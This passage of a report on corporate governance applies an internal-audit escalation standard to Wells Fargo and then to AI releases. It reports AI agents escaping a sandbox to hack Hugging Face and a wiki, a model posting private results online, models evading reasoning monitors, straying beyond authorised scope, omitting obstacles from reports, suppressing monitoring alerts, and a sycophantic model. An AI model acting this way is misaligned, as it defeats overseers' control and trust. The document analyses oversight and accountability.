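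Julian hopes people will conclude from the small sum that the OCC never had a case, while the OCC maintains that its action was fully supported. The sum is poor evidence either way, because the Supreme Court had restricted agencies' use of in-house judges in 2024 and Julian himself expected to win on a legal technicality before any court considered his conduct. The bank's documents are better evidence. Days after the scandal broke in September 2016, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say the auditors had tested for such activity in the retail bank, but "I don't think we did". He says the OCC left out documents showing audit's work on sales quality.

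#### Failing to find and failing to tell

Hsu treated the missing audits and the silence towards the board as separate failings. A better audit plan, or auditors who knew where to look, would have addressed the missing audits. Standard 11.5 covers only the silence, and it applies however the chief audit executive learned of the risk. Julian had no branch audit to cite, but he had the investigators' figures, the newspaper articles and the executives' own ranking. He could have told the directors that the bank had a serious problem and that his department hadn't tested the controls that should have prevented it.

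One failing concealed the other. "Nothing systemic" sounds like the result of a search, but a director can't tell from it whether anyone searched. The risk committee could have found out in May 2015 by asking which audit had tested how branches open accounts.

Julian raised the problem with the executives in 2013, which resembles the first step of the duty. They kept the sales goals, and the OCC found that he never took the problem to the board as a serious concern before October 2016. The case shows that a chief auditor with direct access to the board can know of harm to customers for years without clearly warning the directors, though it can't show how many others have done the same.

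### What makes escalation likelier

Successful warnings rarely become public, because regulators and journalists usually reconstruct what an auditor told the board only after a disaster. If 100 chief audit executives warn their boards and 95 boards deal with the problem, outsiders may hear only about the other five. The published cases therefore probably understate how often auditors speak up and how often their warnings work. Rittenberg's survey has a different bias. It reached people mainly through IIA institutes and websites, so it probably missed auditors who spoke up, lost their jobs and left the profession. None of this evidence shows what share of the risks management accepts is reported to a board.

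The best-supported condition for chief audit executives to speak up is that directors want to hear bad news and make this clear. Miller lists a weak audit committee, and a poor relationship between its chair and the chief audit executive, among the factors that make pressure worse. In one of her examples, auditors reviewing profit sharing at a large government agency found that they had to investigate fraud, and the board's support was critical to finishing and reporting the work. The experiment by Norman and colleagues suggests that the reporting line can't replace this support, because the personal threat the auditors expected discouraged them. A chair can reduce that threat by talking to the chief audit executive between meetings, and above all by thanking her for a warning that turns out to be wrong, since her colleagues will notice how the board treated her.

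A chief audit executive also needs evidence of her own. Miller tells auditors that "facts are your friend", and the Wisconsin School of Business lists unassailable facts among the study's recommendations. Without a branch audit, Julian would have had to rely on other people's figures to challenge the head of the bank's largest business. A board can help by asking every year which of the highest risks internal audit has not tested, and by requiring the chief audit executive to report any reduction in an audit's scope before the work starts.

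A definite limit should also help, though no study here tests this directly. Norman and colleagues found that auditors adjust their ratings to the audience, and a number fixed in advance leaves less room for that. Miller recommends discussing the procedure before a dispute arises. Once it is agreed, the chief audit executive doesn't have to decide whether a particular risk is worth a quarrel, and the manager who accepted the risk has less reason to take a report to the board personally.

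Distance from management is harder to arrange. Roussy's interviews suggest that auditors who see themselves as the top manager's protectors won't escalate much, whatever the rules require. But Julian learned much through the executive committees he sat on, and an auditor who stays away from such meetings may hear of an accepted risk too late. Having no vote on the executives' risk committee wasn't a sufficient precaution by itself. It would have helped if the directors had routinely asked him, without the executives present, what he had heard there that worried him.

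These conditions matter more at an AI developer because the chief audit executive has so little time to speak up. Julian could have corrected himself at any quarterly meeting in the nearly three years between the first Los Angeles Times article and the scandal, while the chief audit executive in the agent case had five days.

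## AI tests and releases that went ahead over objections

Most of the cases below come from OpenAI, and no chief audit executive appears in the published accounts of them. To judge whether Standard 11.5 would have applied, an auditor would ask four questions about each case. Who, if anyone, knowingly accepted a risk? Did the company have a written limit? Did the concern reach senior management? What did the board know, and when? The first two largely determine whether management accepted more risk than the organisation allows, which is what triggers the standard. The other two show how far the warning got without an auditor.

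In the table, "unknown" means that the published facts don't settle the answer.

| Case | Risk knowingly accepted? | Written limit? | Senior management knew? | Board knew? | Would Standard 11.5 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Probably, by executives | Unknown | Yes, by email | Unknown | Probably, if the missing protocols were company rules |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Only a vague doubt | None that could block the launch | Unknown | Unknown | No |
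| ChatGPT, 2022 | Unknown | No safety framework yet | Yes | Reportedly only afterwards | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes | For cyberattacks, but not for hidden reasoning | Yes | Unknown | Only if the safeguards fell short |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No, OpenAI held it back | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Unknown | In part | Yes, in general terms | Unknown | Not for release, possibly for internal use |

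### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times reviewed the emails. Dünya's *OpenAI çalışanları güvenlik risklerine karşı uyarmış*, a Turkish newspaper's summary of the Times report, says executives then told staff to run the tests as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees also reported that OpenAI had not put additional safety protocols in place. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* gives the same account, but it relies on the same Times report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

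Emails are better evidence than the memories of unnamed staff. But the public knows only what a newspaper selected from these emails, and neither summary names the executives or gives the dates of the messages.

#### What the executives accepted

If the account is accurate, the executives knew that monitoring was weak and chose speed, so they accepted a risk even if nobody called it that. It is less clear how large they thought the risk was. They may have believed that the sandbox would hold even without close monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the attack made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had been too weak, which fits that explanation.

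OpenAI already had a reason to doubt the sandbox by the middle of May. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an earlier unreleased model that was told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI recorded the misbehaviour, withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and put the model back into internal use. The company appears to have disclosed the incident at least ten weeks later, the day before it announced the Hugging Face attack.

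If the executives answered the emails before the GitHub incident, they could plausibly say that they trusted the sandbox, but they still had until July to reconsider. If they answered afterwards, they had already seen a model get past the company's restrictions. The versions of the models tested in July also had no guardrails, because testers wanted to see what the models could do, so the sandbox and the monitoring were the main protection for everyone else.

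Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on another incident, saying that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. The hijacking is therefore documented, but the claim about how long staff had known is anonymous. The incident can count as a warning that executives ignored only if it happened before the July test and they knew of it by then.

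#### The limit

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards for High-level models before deployment. Only Critical-level models also needed them during development, and OpenAI first announced in August 2026, after the attack, that it couldn't rule out that level in cybersecurity. The framework also classed "Undermining Safeguards" and "Long-range Autonomy" as research categories, meaning that OpenAI was still studying these dangers and didn't yet have mature tests for them. An agent that breaks out of a test fits both categories, so the public framework gives an auditor little evidence that executives had to monitor these tests more closely.

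The company may have had stricter internal rules. When the employees complained about missing protocols, they could have meant that staff had skipped steps the company already required, or that executives hadn't adopted new ones the employees had proposed. If the protocols were existing rules that the board had approved or relied on, Standard 11.5 would probably have applied, since executives knew of the gap and told staff to hurry. If they were only proposals, the chief audit executive would have had to argue that the directors would never tolerate such tests without proper monitoring. That argument is strong after the GitHub incident but weaker before it. The looser wording of the old Standard 2600 would have made her task easier.

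#### The board and the company's reply

The emails had already reached senior management, where an auditor would normally take a concern after speaking to the risk owner. It isn't publicly known whether anyone passed them on to the directors before July. The subject was within the remit of the Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. A chief audit executive could have sent the committee one page with the emails, the executives' answer and the date of the GitHub incident.

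California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Even if the attack was foreseeable, that would not show that managers accepted the risk, because they can accept only a risk they know about, at least in outline, and a company can fail to notice a risk it should have foreseen.

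OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". Responding to the lawsuit in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesman Drew Pusateri argued that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Those reports and safeguards came after the attack, so they don't show whether executives dismissed a warning beforehand.

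OpenAI has since set out more of what it expects. In August, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff couldn't continue their training runs until the runs met new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. If two employees sent the same emails today and got the same answer, an auditor could much more easily name the rule that the executives had set aside.

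### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

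Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The formal tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI considered holding back the update on the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI thus knowingly overruled a doubt, but nobody had explicitly raised sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. The admission is credible because it counts against the company. OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision, and doesn't mention the board.

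OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it used most tests of this kind to track progress instead of blocking launches. A written description of good behaviour doesn't limit risk if managers can release a model that departs from it.

Standard 11.5 wouldn't have applied to the launch, because nobody had established how sycophantic the model was and OpenAI had set no limit to compare that with. The chief audit executive could still have reported an ordinary finding that OpenAI discouraged sycophancy but didn't test for it. She could also have questioned the evidence that outweighed the testers' objections. OpenAI accepts that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, yet it relied on users' approval to judge a model it had partly trained on users' approval. Even without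 machine learning expertise, she could have seen that this check can't reliably catch a fault caused by that training.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. If an auditor had learned of the problem that weekend, management would have resolved it before she had to go above them.

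OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches when testers' impressions point to behaviour problems, even if the user trials look good. An executive who overruled the testers now would be going against that published commitment, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the directors had adopted it as the company's limit on acceptable risk.

### What the board heard in 2022 and 2023

Other OpenAI cases mainly concern the fourth question. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) notes that the directors apparently learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI didn't introduce its Preparedness Framework until late 2023, so an auditor could not have measured the release against it.

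Directors who learn of a launch from social media haven't had a chance to set a risk limit for it, but that doesn't show that the launch exceeded a limit or that anyone had warned the executives against it. A chief audit executive would have had a better case for telling the board under Standard 8.1, because a planned public release of a new kind of product surely matters for the board's oversight.

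In another case, an employee rather than an auditor warned the board. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology. The company told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI (Fortune, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, then sent the directors a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and denied that the memo was the reason.

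Senior management knew of the break-in, and the board had at least Aschenbrenner's memo. But the case lacks a limit on risk. Unless the directors had decided how much protection against foreign spies they wanted, executives could dispute his judgement that the company did too little. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, he also lacked the protection against removal that the IIA's Standards are meant to give a chief audit executive.

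### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model despite known dangers, and by the end of the month it had decided to hold back the next version.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity. The company restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Only a small group of testers would get all of them, according to Axios' September story *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

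The main objection concerned a different danger, that Astra's reasoning would be harder to monitor. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, to catch it planning something forbidden. A letter of 9 September from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticises OpenAI for launching Astra although OpenAI had itself disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when aware of being monitored. The letter adds that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on to investigate the Hugging Face attack, had warned about technical changes to Astra's chain of thought. It doesn't make clear whether OpenAI heard those warnings before the launch.

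OpenAI knew about the weaker monitoring. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, devotes more than 25 pages to monitorability, including an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. So the company knowingly accepted both that weakness and the cyber risk. Under its framework, the decision belonged to management, but the public doesn't know who made it.

Whether management exceeded the written limit has a different answer for each of the two risks. For cyberattacks, OpenAI had to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An auditor would ask whether the restrictions did this and whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the launch. If the group recommended it and the evidence showed the safeguards were sufficient, management had stayed within the limit and Standard 11.5 wouldn't apply. If the group wanted stronger safeguards and executives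 declined, the chief audit executive would have a serious case for telling the board. Neither the group's recommendation nor what the Safety and Security Committee knew is public.

The framework's High and Critical levels set no limit on how much monitoring can weaken, because "Undermining Safeguards" is only a research category. A chief audit executive could therefore hardly conclude that Astra exceeded the company's tolerance. But she could tell the directors that the company had released a model that was harder to monitor than earlier ones, and ask how much harder they would allow the next one to be.

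Restrictions on cyber abilities also need monitoring after launch. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that selected, approved customers got it first and that OpenAI plans to extend it to everyone in the same customer programme. If limiting the number of users is one of the safeguards, each extension weakens it. An auditor should treat the extension as a new release decision that needs its own evidence.

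GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of management resolving a risk itself. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that its safety standards were the reason. Executives who postpone a release have not accepted the risk of releasing it, so Standard 11.5 doesn't apply, just as it didn't apply when Martin Keogh postponed the invented agent.

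OpenAI probably decided differently on the two models because restrictions work better against one danger than the other. It could reduce the danger of customers using Astra for cyberattacks by refusing such requests and choosing who got the full version. Choosing customers carefully does much less about a model that strays from its task on its own. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the two decisions. Commercial pressure may also have mattered, and Astra had the advantage of coming first.

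OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and places it at the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in speeding up AI research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. He writes that OpenAI doesn't seem to have a plan to fix the evasion, and he doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

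OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. For Standard 11.5, the comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra matters more. If the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 was still there in November, executives accepted a risk that they had refused in September, and they would have to explain what had changed. An auditor could find out in a day whether the fault remained by running GPT-6.2 through the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, or by asking for the results if the safety team had already run them.

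### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some employees want the companies to use such models only internally, and others want them to stop training new ones. Staff also told her they fear executives will put profits first.

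It is plausible that many people inside the companies disagree, since so many sources describe the same debate. But the sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how widespread the doubts are or check what the sources know about a particular model. Statements made under people's own names are more general. Anthropic's alignment lead, for instance, wrote on X in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He was quoting an essay by the company's chief executive, so senior management there knew of the general concern. It is not known whether any executive has received and rejected a specific warning about one of these models, or what either board has heard.

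An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when it costs money. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Standard 11.5 doesn't yet apply to the release of these models, because the article reports a fear that executives will one day launch an unsafe model, not a decision to launch one. A chief audit executive should still follow up on the article. She could ask the safety staff which models they mean and whether they have put their doubts in writing to anyone with the power to act. She shouldn't assume that the directors will read the article and draw their own conclusions. David Julian of Wells Fargo made a similar argument about what his directors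 already knew, and his regulator rejected it.

Internal use is different because executives have already accepted some risk by using the models. Bonta's lawsuit refers to an OpenAI report from early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model could use tools. The chief audit executive would first have to establish whether OpenAI had fixed the fault. If agents can still switch off the monitoring and executives keep them running, she can compare that documented fact with the company's own safeguards.

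California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. According to Transformer, the reports are private and have no minimum standard, and a single adviser reviews them. A chief audit executive could compare each report with what the safety staff tell her and with what the board receives. If the report to the state is more reassuring than the staff's account, the directors need to know before the next one goes out.
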